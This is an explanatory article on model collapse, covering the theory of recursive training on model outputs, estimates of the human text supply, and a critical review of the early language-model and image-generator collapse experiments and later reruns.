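# Model collapse and the claim that AI cannot surpass human data by training on its own outputs

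## What it means to train a model on model outputs

Model collapse is the degradation that appears when people train a series of generative models (programs that produce new text, images or other data resembling their training examples), each on the output of the one before it. The name dates from May 2023, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues posted a preprint called *The Curse of Recursion*. Other groups ran similar experiments on image generators that year. The idea reached a wide public in July 2024, when *Nature* published a paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) reported that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, with the rare parts of the original data disappearing.

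Commentators have concluded from this that AI text on the web will make later models worse, and that AI cannot surpass its human training data by learning from its own output. Whether either conclusion is right depends on details of how models learn from text, so those details come first.

### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word (in English, about 0.8 words on average). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

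p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

After "The capital of France is", a decent model gives most of the probability to "Paris", a little to "a" or "the", and a tiny amount to "Lyon".

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they start with random parameters and adjust them over trillions of tokens so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions with good answers. If each round of a collapse experiment fine-tunes a fresh copy of a pretrained model, as in the *Nature* experiments on language models, then each round also starts with what that model had already learned from human text.

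To write text, the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature, written τ, changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At τ = 1, the third comes up about once in a hundred draws. At τ = 0.5, it comes up about once in eight thousand. People use low temperatures because they make output more reliable, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that they also prune rare events from the generated text. When models are trained in a loop, that text becomes the next training set.

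The usual score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁) )

A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The small model in the *Nature* paper had a perplexity of 115 on a set of Wikipedia articles before it was fine-tuned on similar text, and 34 afterward.

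Perplexity is an average, so it can hide losses in the tail, the low-probability part of a distribution, which includes things such as unusual surnames, minority dialects and programming languages with few users. In *Position*, a critical review of the field, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish test error on real data, which is the expected error over the whole distribution of real data, from the expected error on rare cases only. The error on rare cases can get worse while test error on real data stays the same. Shumailov and colleagues care about the tail partly for fairness, since rare events are often the ones relevant to marginalised groups.

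### The loop of generations

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. In the basic collapse set-up, researchers train model 0 on human data, sample a dataset from it, train model 1 on that dataset, and so on. Each round is a generation. Xie and Hu write the training data at round t as a mixture:

D_t = (1 − λ_t) × D₀ + λ_t × p_t

Training on model outputs can mean replacing data or accumulating it. When data is replaced, every model after the first trains only on its predecessor's output. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the early papers that warned of model collapse assumed this. When data accumulates, each generation trains on the original human data plus all the synthetic data made so far. If every round adds as much text as the original set held, the human share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but all the human text stays in the training set. Accumulation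 is more like the web, because existing text isn't deleted after a model is trained.

Real loops also involve more than one model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines the unintentional case, in which one company's model is trained on text that another company's model left online. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in a wide range of settings, a model in a network of models collapses if information reaches it from an unstable source, meaning models that keep retraining with no stable input of their own. A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model supplying that data draws only on stable sources. Training on synthetic data therefore doesn't always put a model in a collapsing loop, though much of the public argument treats the two as the same.

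Researchers disagree on what counts as collapse. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when the model begins to lose information about the tail, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and has often lost most of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in test error to error that grows without limit. Researchers using different definitions can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues retrained a generator of face images and saw its error double by the fifth generation and then level off, which they called collapse. A year later, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same plot as a sign that keeping earlier data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

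### How much human text there is

Developers turned to synthetic data largely because they expected to run short of human-written data. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and its training data, imply that developers make the best use of a computing budget by training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The need for data then grows with about the square root of computing power, which is faster than the supply of text on the web grows.

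The usual estimate of the supply of text comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, which was heavily revised in 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) multiplied the size of Google's index (about 250 billion pages) by the plain text on an average page (about 7,000 bytes, at four bytes to a token). After accounting for the uncertainty in each factor, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. Much of that is junk, but models can also benefit from reading the good part more than once. The researchers therefore assumed that 10 to 40% of the deduplicated text is usable without loss, and that repetition multiplies its value by three to five. They call the result the effective stock, and the summary Epoch published with the revision puts it at about 300 trillion tokens (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

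| Quantity | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (an open archive of web pages), raw | 130 | 100–260 (95%) |
| Indexed web, raw | 510 | 130–2,100 (95%) |
| Whole web, including pages outside search engines, raw | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 (95%) |
| Effective stock of public human text | 300 | 100–1,000 (90%) |

Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Combining that trend with a projection of computing power, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Many companies train smaller models on more data than the scaling laws recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. If they exceed the recommendation by a factor of five, the date moves to 2027.

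These estimates are uncertain. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, from a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. The estimate then rose fivefold because carefully filtered web text proved better than curated collections such as books and papers, and by another factor of two to five because models can tolerate several passes over the same text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives the old figure of about 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens for high-quality text on the public internet, which is less than Llama 3 had already used.

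Schaeffer and colleagues err in the other direction. They put the total of available pretraining tokens at 1 quadrillion (1,000 trillion) and cite Epoch, but that is the top of Epoch's interval for the effective stock and more than three times its central estimate. The difference has little effect on their argument. Villalobos and colleagues do mention a quadrillion tokens, but for text on closed platforms like Facebook, and again for messaging apps, neither of which is public.

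A separate, later estimate from Epoch AI, which also counts images, video and repeated passes over the same data, puts the supply at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion token-equivalents by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data overall will not, chiefly because models can generate data for training in reasoning. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is more pessimistic about the current supply of human text. It measures the shortage as the ratio of available human text to the amount the scaling laws call for. For a next generation of models with 100 times the computing power, and so ten times the data, it puts this ratio at around 10%, which assumes that today's largest training runs already use nearly all the available human text.

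By then, synthetic text was already common in training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a "data wall" beyond which dense, informative text becomes prohibitively scarce, and says laboratories were spending heavily on machine-rephrased web pages to get around it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) observed in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* that synthetic data was established in the later stages of training, but that its effects in pretraining remained poorly understood.

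OpenAI alone was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this amounts to 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. This text can be seen as a new supply of training data or as a contaminant.

### Two claims

The pollution claim is that AI text published online will end up in later training sets and make future models worse. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that publishing such text at scale "will pollute the collection of data to train their successors". A 2023 article in *Scientific American*, which Schaeffer and colleagues quote, went further and called even small quantities eventually "poisonous to the model being trained". "Worse" could mean worse than present models, or only worse than future models would have been on clean data. The second is much easier to satisfy,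 since bad text can hold back a model that still beats its predecessor because of more computing power and better methods.

The ceiling claim holds that training on model outputs cannot take models beyond what the human data contained, however developers arrange the training. The claim is testable only if "contained" refers to abilities, such as the problems that a model trained on the human data alone could solve, or that any person had solved. If "contained" covers everything that follows logically from the data, a textbook that lists the axioms already contains every new theorem, and no mathematical result could disprove the claim.

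The pollution claim and the ceiling claim need different evidence. The pollution claim is a forecast about ordinary conditions, so it depends on how much AI text ends up in training sets, how well filters work, and whether the older human text stays in the mix. The ceiling claim is that no procedure can get past the limit, so a single one that does would refute it. An experiment in which unfiltered output degrades the next model supports the pollution claim to the extent that its conditions resemble the web. It supports the ceiling claim only for procedures that, like the experiment's, don't select among outputs or add anything from outside.

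Refuting one of these claims would not refute the other either. Suppose a company trains a model on its own mathematical proofs, after a proof checker has removed the wrong ones, and the model goes on to solve problems that nobody had solved. That would refute the ceiling claim but not the pollution claim, since nobody can run a proof checker over the web. Showing that pollution is harmless would not refute the ceiling claim, because a model might retrain on its own output forever without getting worse or better.

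Villalobos and colleagues took a middle position on whether human data sets a ceiling for AI. They thought that AI would probably need to learn from the world at some point, through users' messages, sensors or experiments, to surpass human knowledge about the real world. These sources provide external signals, meaning information about correctness that does not come from the model's own output distribution. Their view allows for training on model outputs, as long as something outside the model helps identify which ones are right.

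Blind recursion, where every output goes into the next training set whatever its quality, is only one way to use model-written data. Developers have at least four others:

- Checking: a verifier, which can be a program, a proof checker, a person or another model, accepts or rejects outputs before anyone trains on them.
- Self-training on checked answers: a model attempts many problems, and developers train it further on the attempts that passed the check.
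- Distillation: developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger.
- Curated text: a model rephrases human web pages or writes textbook-style material, and developers filter the result and usually mix it with human text for pretraining.

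## How repeated sampling loses rare events and lets errors build up

The loop is easiest to analyse when each model's output replaces the previous training data and nobody filters that output or adds anything to it. For very simple models, researchers can work out exactly what happens.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that each generation can pass on to the next:

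- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A sample is a random draw, so it over-represents some outcomes and misses others. Shumailov and colleagues regard this as the primary error. It disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution it is trying to learn.
- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for instance from a bias in the optimisation algorithm or a poor choice of objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a model that could represent anything.

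Their example of limited expressiveness is a single Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted to data from two. If half the data cluster around −2 and half around +2, each with a variance of 1, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. It makes values near 0 more than three times as common as they were in the original data. The next generation fits a Gaussian to Gaussian data, which it can do perfectly, so without the other two errors nothing changes after the first round.

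Learning errors that recur in the same direction build up faster over generations than random sampling errors, which partly cancel out. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats the training loop as a random walk of the model's parameters. Suppose the model estimates only the mean of a Gaussian with a variance of 1, using n samples per generation. Sampling error moves the estimate by about 1/√n each time, in a random direction, so after T generations it is typically √(T/n) away from the truth. If the learning procedure also errs by 1/√n in the same direction every time, that adds T/√n. With 10,000 samples per generation and 100 generations, the random errors come to about 0.1 and the bias to 1.

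Larger samples make the steps smaller. Xu and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate can stay close to the truth indefinitely if the sample size at generation t grows slightly faster than t. If the estimate has a bias of the size above, the sample size has to grow faster than t².

### Discrete outcomes

Suppose a model is only a list of outcomes and their probabilities, and training it means counting how often each outcome occurs in the sample. It can represent any distribution over those outcomes, and it learns without bias, so its only errors come from sampling.

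An outcome with a probability of 1/1000 turns up once, on average, in 1,000 samples. The chance that a particular sample misses it altogether is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the sample does miss it, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.

This loop is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. As long as two or more outcomes survive, sampling can still eliminate one. Once a single outcome is left, every later sample consists of that outcome, so the chain is in an absorbing state, one it cannot leave. The chain has no other absorbing states, and Shumailov and colleagues show that it ends in a single-outcome state with probability 1. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) introduced the name "total collapse" for this.

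Which outcome survives is a matter of luck. Averaged over many runs, an outcome's probability stays at its starting value. An outcome that starts with probability q therefore has probability q of being the sole survivor and probability 1 − q of disappearing. A 1-in-1000 outcome ends up as the only one left in about one run out of a thousand.

None of this gives a date. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved how quickly individual outcomes disappear. If an outcome occurred λ times in the original data, then

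Pr(it survives k generations) ≥ 1 − exp(−λ g_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_k₊₁ = 1 − exp(−g_k)

For rare outcomes, the bound is close to exact. An outcome that occurred once has a 37% chance of having disappeared after one generation, 53% after two and 84% after ten. As k grows, g_k approaches 2/k, so an outcome has a 50% chance of lasting roughly 2.9λ generations, or about 290 generations for a word that appeared 100 times.

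Suresh and colleagues also checked the result on n-gram models, which are tables of how often short sequences of words occur. They built the models from Wikipedia text and drew a million tokens per generation. The theory covers only single words, but its predictions closely matched the loss of vocabulary for longer sequences too.

### Gaussian distributions

In the continuous version of the loop, each generation estimates a mean and a variance from n samples, then draws n new samples from the Gaussian with those values. Shumailov and colleagues proved that for any fixed n, as the number of generations k grows,

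E[W₂²] → ∞ and σ_k² → 0 with probability 1

W₂, the Wasserstein-2 distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn the latest Gaussian into the original distribution. In most runs, the model doesn't keep moving further from the original distribution while its output becomes less and less varied.

This can be derived in a few lines for one dimension, starting from a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The recursion, as Suresh and colleagues write it, amounts to

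μ_k₊₁ = μ_k + σ_k Z / √n

σ²_k₊₁ = σ²_k × C

where Z is a standard normal draw and C is a random factor (a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1) whose average is exactly 1.

Because C averages 1, the average variance over many runs stays at σ₀² forever. In a typical run it shrinks all the same. If C were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one of each would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance. For the actual factor, the average of log C is about −1/(n − 1), which gives

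typical σ_k² ≈ σ₀² × exp(−k/(n − 1))

With n samples per generation, the typical variance halves every (n − 1) × ln 2 generations, or about 69 generations when n is 100. The average variance across runs stays constant because the variance becomes enormous in a few of them.

The same thing happens to the mean. Each step has an average squared size of σ₀²/n, and the steps are uncorrelated, so the expected squared displacement after k generations is k σ₀²/n. This grows without limit. In a typical run, however, the steps shrink together with the variance, and their squared sizes add up to roughly

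(σ₀²/n) × (1 + e^(−1/(n−1)) + e^(−2/(n−1)) + …) ≈ σ₀²

So the mean converges with probability 1, as Suresh and colleagues proved. Its limit is typically about one original standard deviation from its starting value, whatever the sample size.

In one dimension, W₂² is (μ_k − μ₀)² + (σ_k − σ₀)². The expected value of the second term never exceeds 2σ₀², so the divergence comes entirely from the mean. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point and use it to show that the disappearance of the tail does not cause the divergence. In a typical run, the second term approaches σ₀² because σ_k goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues get this detail wrong and say that the term itself goes to zero.

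A simulation by Xu and colleagues shows how far a few runs can pull the average. They did 10,000 runs with 100 samples per generation. They assumed that the mean was known and estimated only the variance, which started at 1. The variance had fallen to 0.05 or less in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500. But by generation 500 the largest variance was above 10,000, and the average squared error was above 12,000. The run with the largest variance accounts for at least 10,000 of that average (10,000² divided by 10,000 runs). Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should define collapse by what probably happens in a single run, since developers train one series of models, not thousands. This seems right for predicting what will happen to an actual model.

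Suresh and colleagues also proved a rate for the Gaussian loop:

Pr(σ_k > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1))

With 100 samples, it takes about 2,100 generations before the bound guarantees a 95% chance that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its original value. By the derivation above, a typical run reaches that level in about 460 generations. The bound is loose, but both figures grow in proportion to the sample size.

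### Genetic drift and the timescale of collapse

Population geneticists studied the discrete loop in the 1920s and 1930s using the Wright–Fisher model. In this model, a population has a fixed number of copies of a gene, and each copy in the next generation duplicates one drawn at random from the current generation. No variant of the gene has an advantage, yet variants disappear by chance, as rare surnames do in small villages. Geneticists call this genetic drift.

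This is the same process as the counting loop described above, with gene copies corresponding to training samples and variants to outcomes. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) made this connection for language and image models. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) took it further and used geneticists' measure of diversity, the probability that two random draws differ. With n samples per generation, the expected value of this measure is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 1,000 samples, it falls by 0.1% per generation, but the same loop has a 37% chance of losing a 1-in-1000 outcome in the first generation.

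Schaeffer and colleagues used the discrete loop to argue that total collapse is very far away. They put the expected time to total collapse at

E[generations] ∝ D × H

where D is the number of samples per generation and H is the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. For N equally likely outcomes, H is log N. With a quadrillion tokens of text, they conclude, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

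The genetic literature makes it possible to check the formula. Baxter, Blythe and McKane, in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, solved the Wright–Fisher model for any number of variants, using the standard approximation for large populations. For outcomes with starting probabilities x_i, their result becomes

E[generations to total collapse] = −2D × Σ (1 − x_i) ln(1 − x_i)

This equals 2D times the entropy, the formula Schaeffer and colleagues give, when there are two outcomes but not when there are more. Each term −(1 − x_i) ln(1 − x_i) is at most x_i, and the x_i sum to 1, so the expected time cannot exceed 2D however many outcomes there are. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes, it is just under 2D, while the entropy formula gives 13.8D. Schaeffer and colleagues report that simulations from uniform starts confirmed their formula, which is hard to reconcile with the exact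 result.

Tracing the samples backward explains the limit. Every sample is a copy of one in the previous generation, and two samples sometimes copy the same one. On average, the whole current dataset descends from a single sample about 2D generations back, so all of it shows that sample's outcome, no matter how many other outcomes existed then.

The mistake barely affects what Schaeffer and colleagues say about total collapse, since two quadrillion generations are as far out of reach as any larger number. Their remark about the onset is more misleading, because the loss of the tail begins in the first generation. They do acknowledge that total collapse is only the most extreme outcome, and they also simulated the gradual fall in entropy. The formulas above give these times for a loop with 1,000 samples per generation:

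| Event | Generations |
|---|---|
| An outcome of probability 1/1000 is more likely gone than not | 2 |
| An outcome of probability 1/100 reaches even odds of being gone | just under 30 |
| The expected chance that two random draws differ has halved | 693 |
| One outcome is left, starting from 1,000 equally likely ones (average) | about 2,000 |

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, added a simple formula for when the first outcome disappears. With N samples per generation, they put the chance that an outcome of starting probability p is gone by generation τ at

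exp(−2Np/τ)

and combine these chances across all outcomes. The formula agrees with the result of Suresh and colleagues once many generations have passed. It is poor for the first few: for the 1-in-1000 outcome it gives a 14% chance of loss after one generation, where the true figure is 37%. In a test with 100 outcomes and a million samples per generation, the formula predicted the first loss after 46 generations on average, and 1,000 simulations gave 45.6. Total collapse from the same start would take close to two million generations.

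How worrying this is depends partly on what counts as an outcome. Common words occur billions of times in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so a counting model would keep them for any realistic number of generations. Most long sentences occur only once. If every sample in a dataset is different, a counting model loses 37% of them in the first generation, 84% within ten and about 98% within a hundred. Unlike a counting model, a language model can write sentences that were not in its training data, including ones its predecessors had lost.

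### Trained networks

Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument about absorbing states to models in general. They reason that computers store parameters with finite precision, so a model has only finitely many possible states. The model must also be able to represent a distribution with a single outcome. In practice, language models usually give every token at least a tiny probability, so something lost from the training data can reappear later.

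Gilestro measured how far small trained networks depart from pure drift. Two networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious items. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs, going from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding a single term to the counting model in each case, a mutation rate for the sequence networks and a temperature for the image generator.

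Benati and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small network followed pure drift almost exactly. They trained it on sequences that moved among 30 states, then retrained it each round on 100,000 samples of its own output. Over 100 runs, it took about 310 rounds on average for any state to vanish, and the spread of times matched their formula. They infer that the architecture makes little difference in their setting. This probably doesn't generalise, because a network that only has to learn a 30-by-30 table of transition probabilities is close to a counting model, and Gilestro's networks drifted at clearly different speeds.

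Collapse can also push a model's output towards noise rather than a single repeated outcome. Diffusion models create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The software stops slightly before the end, where the calculation becomes unstable, so a little noise remains in the image. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that this leftover noise alone makes a loop drift away from the data, even if every model learns perfectly. Fine structure fades first, and coarse features such as the average last longer. Each round of their loop includes some fresh real data, and as that share goes to zero, the distribution the loop settles into approaches pure Gaussian noise. In the same idealised setting, stopping closer and closer to the end in successive rounds prevents the drift from compounding.

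These departures make collapse harder to measure. Gilestro's smoothing networks kept some probability on nearly everything, so counting the rare items that survived understated the damage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found a similar problem with clothing images in a loop that mixed in real images and added noise to some of the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level.

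## What the first collapse experiments measured

The theorems describe what happens if the loop runs long enough. Experiments on trained networks are much shorter, and their results also depend on how the software picks words, where each generation's training starts, and what the researchers choose to measure.

### The *Nature* experiment on a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and ran this loop:

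1. Fine-tune OPT-125m on the human text. Its perplexity on held-out articles fell from 115 to 34.
2. Show the model each block of the original training set and have it write the next 64 tokens by five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the best one at the end. The continuations form a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
3. Fine-tune the next model on the synthetic dataset, then go back to step 2 with the same human blocks as prompts.

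They continued for nine generations after the first model and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

In one version, the training data after the first model contained no original text, and each model made five passes over its data. The later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse, which implies a range of 54 to 62. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data and made ten passes. The degradation was minor, with perplexity no higher than the low 40s. Because the number of passes also changed, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the human text.

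*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalyses the published curves, finds that perplexity rises sharply within one generation and then levels off. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the curve from the same experiment, in the 2023 preprint, as rising, falling slightly and settling 12.5 to 50% above the first model's perplexity. The first model started at 34, so the curve would settle at about 38 to 51, an increase of 4 to 17 points. The loss of 20 to 28 points is therefore probably the peak of the curve and not the level where it settled.

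OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning. Even with a perplexity of 62, models that had seen only generated text since pretraining predicted Wikipedia much better than the original model did. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn some of the task from generated data.

Their printed example of the output looks much worse than the perplexity figures suggest. The prompt is a passage about medieval church builders:

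- Generation 0 continues with Revival architecture, and places an 18th-century church in the late 19th century.
- Generation 1 mentions a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires and wanders off to Pope Innocent III.
- Generation 5 lists languages, from English to Kyrgyz.
- Generation 9 claims that some place has the world's largest populations of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits.

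This is one passage out of many thousands, so it shows what can go wrong and says little about how often it does.

A more systematic comparison uses the first model to score the text of every generation. Later generations contain a growing share of typical sequences, to which this model assigns high probability, and this fits the loss of rare material. They also contain a growing minority of sequences that the first model would almost never produce, as new errors accumulate.

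Generated text often repeats phrases, so Shumailov and colleagues also checked whether repetition alone caused the collapse. They applied a repetition penalty of 2.0, which lowers the score of words the model has already used. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and they concluded that the models were at least as prone to collapse as before. The test rules out repetition as the only cause, but a strong penalty also pushes the model away from ordinary words that any text has to repeat, so it probably made the training data worse in a new way.

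The choice of beam search matters more. Even if the first model had learned the distribution of Wikipedia text perfectly, beam search would return only very probable continuations, so the next training set would lose variety in the first round. Beam search also doesn't choose words at random, yet Shumailov and colleagues regard random sampling error as the primary cause of collapse. Their language experiment therefore doesn't directly test the mechanism in their theorems.

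The experiment also covered only fine-tuning of OPT-125m, a model thousands of times smaller than leading ones, and nobody discarded bad outputs before the next round. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat the work with larger models and without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. Some features of the design made collapse milder. Every generation used human text as prompts, and at each step the researchers carried forward the model that scored best on human validation text.

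### Image generators and "model autophagy disorder"

In July 2023, about five weeks after the preprint on language models, a group at Rice University and Stanford posted a study of image generators, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2023). The group called the problem "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained every model from scratch, so no weights carried over knowledge from earlier models. They trained one series of models on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on 60,000 handwritten digits.

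The experiments tracked three metrics. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Precision measures quality as the share of generated images that look like real ones. Recall measures diversity as the share of real images that the generator could plausibly have produced.

The study compares three loops:

- In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trains only on generated images.
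- In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model also trains on the original set of real images.
- In the fresh data loop, each model trains on generated images plus real images that no earlier model has seen.

Alemohammad and colleagues also varied what they call sampling bias. People usually publish the generated images that look good, and generators have a setting that makes images more typical but less varied. In the fully synthetic loop without this bias, quality and diversity both fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and the generated digits were illegible by generation 10. With the bias, quality held up but diversity fell faster. The digits stayed realistic, but by generation 10 the model was drawing nearly the same ten digits over and over.

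"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" criticises the language-model preprint, "The Curse of Recursion", for leaving out sampling bias. The criticism is correct for the preprint's simpler models, but its OPT-125m experiment generated text with beam search, which strongly favours probable text. The OPT-125m result is therefore closer to the biased image loops than to the unbiased ones.

Keeping the original photographs slowed the decline. For the faces, Alemohammad and colleagues added 70,000 synthetic images to the training pool each generation, so by the fifth generation one image in five was a real photograph. By then the FID had about doubled. They concluded that fixed real data only delays an inevitable degradation. The face experiment doesn't show that the degradation is inevitable, because it covered only a handful of generations and the FID levelled off after the fifth.

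In the fresh data loop, the error settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. Alemohammad and colleagues explored this loop mostly with Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, where they could work out how many real samples alone would give the same accuracy as a given mix of real and synthetic data. Without sampling bias, adding synthetic data always helped in their simulations, because it carried information from real samples that earlier models had been trained on. With sampling bias, it helped only up to a threshold, which was lower when the bias was stronger. The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data also shrank as the amount of real data grew. These results are less pessimistic than the paper's abstract, which says future models are "doomed" without enough fresh real data.

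### Eight meanings of collapse

Many of the 28 papers that Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed give no explicit definition of collapse, and some change definitions along the way. The review sorts the eight meanings into three families. The table applies each one to the OPT-125m experiment with no human text kept:

| Family | What counts as collapse | OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|
| Test error on real data | A catastrophic rise | Depends on the threshold, which papers often leave open |
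| | Any rise compared with training on real data alone | Yes |
| | A rise without limit | No sign of it in nine generations |
| Shape of the distribution | Variety shrinks toward zero | Output becomes more typical, but far from uniform |
| | Whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | Not measured |
| | The tail of the real data vanishes | Disputed |
| | Output appears that the real data would not contain | Yes |
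| Value of more data | Error stops falling with added data in the way scaling laws predict | Not measured |

Schaeffer and colleagues say the experiment shows no collapse in the sense of unlimited error, lost clusters or a lost tail. They are right about unlimited error, but their case on clusters and the tail is weak. It rests on the perplexity curve, which can hide losses on rare cases, and on the finding that later models write text to which the first model assigns high probability. A shrinking tail would also shift text toward what the first model finds probable. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether clusters or the tail were lost.

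The definitions also explain why Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the face experiment differently. A doubled FID is collapse if any rise in error counts, but not if the error has to grow forever. Alemohammad and colleagues do give a formal definition, in which the expected distance from the real data "grows with" the number of generations. Taken literally, this excludes a curve that has gone flat but includes one that keeps rising toward a limit.

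Xie and Hu still define collapse broadly, as any performance loss from training on growing amounts of synthetic data, then describe it as generally irreversible, with recovery "nearly impossible". That description is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a small rise in perplexity counts as collapse, yet a developer can undo it by going back to the earlier data. For someone deciding what to train on, the size of the loss and the kinds of text affected matter more than whether the loss is called collapse.

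### Later tests on more models

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the OPT-125m experiment without beam search and without human prompts. Every generation fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. The previous model had written them from an empty prompt at temperature 1. Perplexity on human text started at 47. Ten generations later it depended on how much fresh human text went into each training set:

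| Fresh human text per generation | Perplexity | Rare words still present, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

So the degradation doesn't depend on beam search. Without fresh text, perplexity more than doubled, a larger relative increase than in the *Nature* paper. The missing prompts may explain part of the difference, but Le also used only about an eighth as much text per generation.

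Drift alone, the chance loss of words in a counting model, would have left 33% of the rare words, but 59% survived. Le attributes the difference to the pretrained weights, which can supply words that have dropped out of the training text. Simple word-count models trained on books by Darwin and Melville have no pretrained weights, and their share of surviving rare words stayed within three percentage points of what drift predicted.

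Le also tried a filter that favors typical text. When each generation trained only on the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, stayed closer to the original design by using beam search and human prompts. They also tested GPT-2 and a larger OPT model with 350 million parameters. A single model retrained on its own output got much worse over ten rounds. The larger OPT model started out better than the small one but deteriorated more in the later rounds. Switching the small model from beam search to sampling at temperature 1 raised perplexity in the early rounds and lowered it by a similar amount later. Together with Le's filtering result, this suggests that narrow decoding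 reduces variety more than it worsens average prediction.

Hodel and West mainly studied loops with several models. They divided the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model, pooled what the copies wrote, and divided it again for the next round. A single model was best only for the first two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, four copies had the lowest average perplexity, except with the larger OPT model, where sixteen did. The sixteen copies started badly because each had little data, then improved while training only on model output. The prompts were still human text, so some information kept entering the loop from outside.

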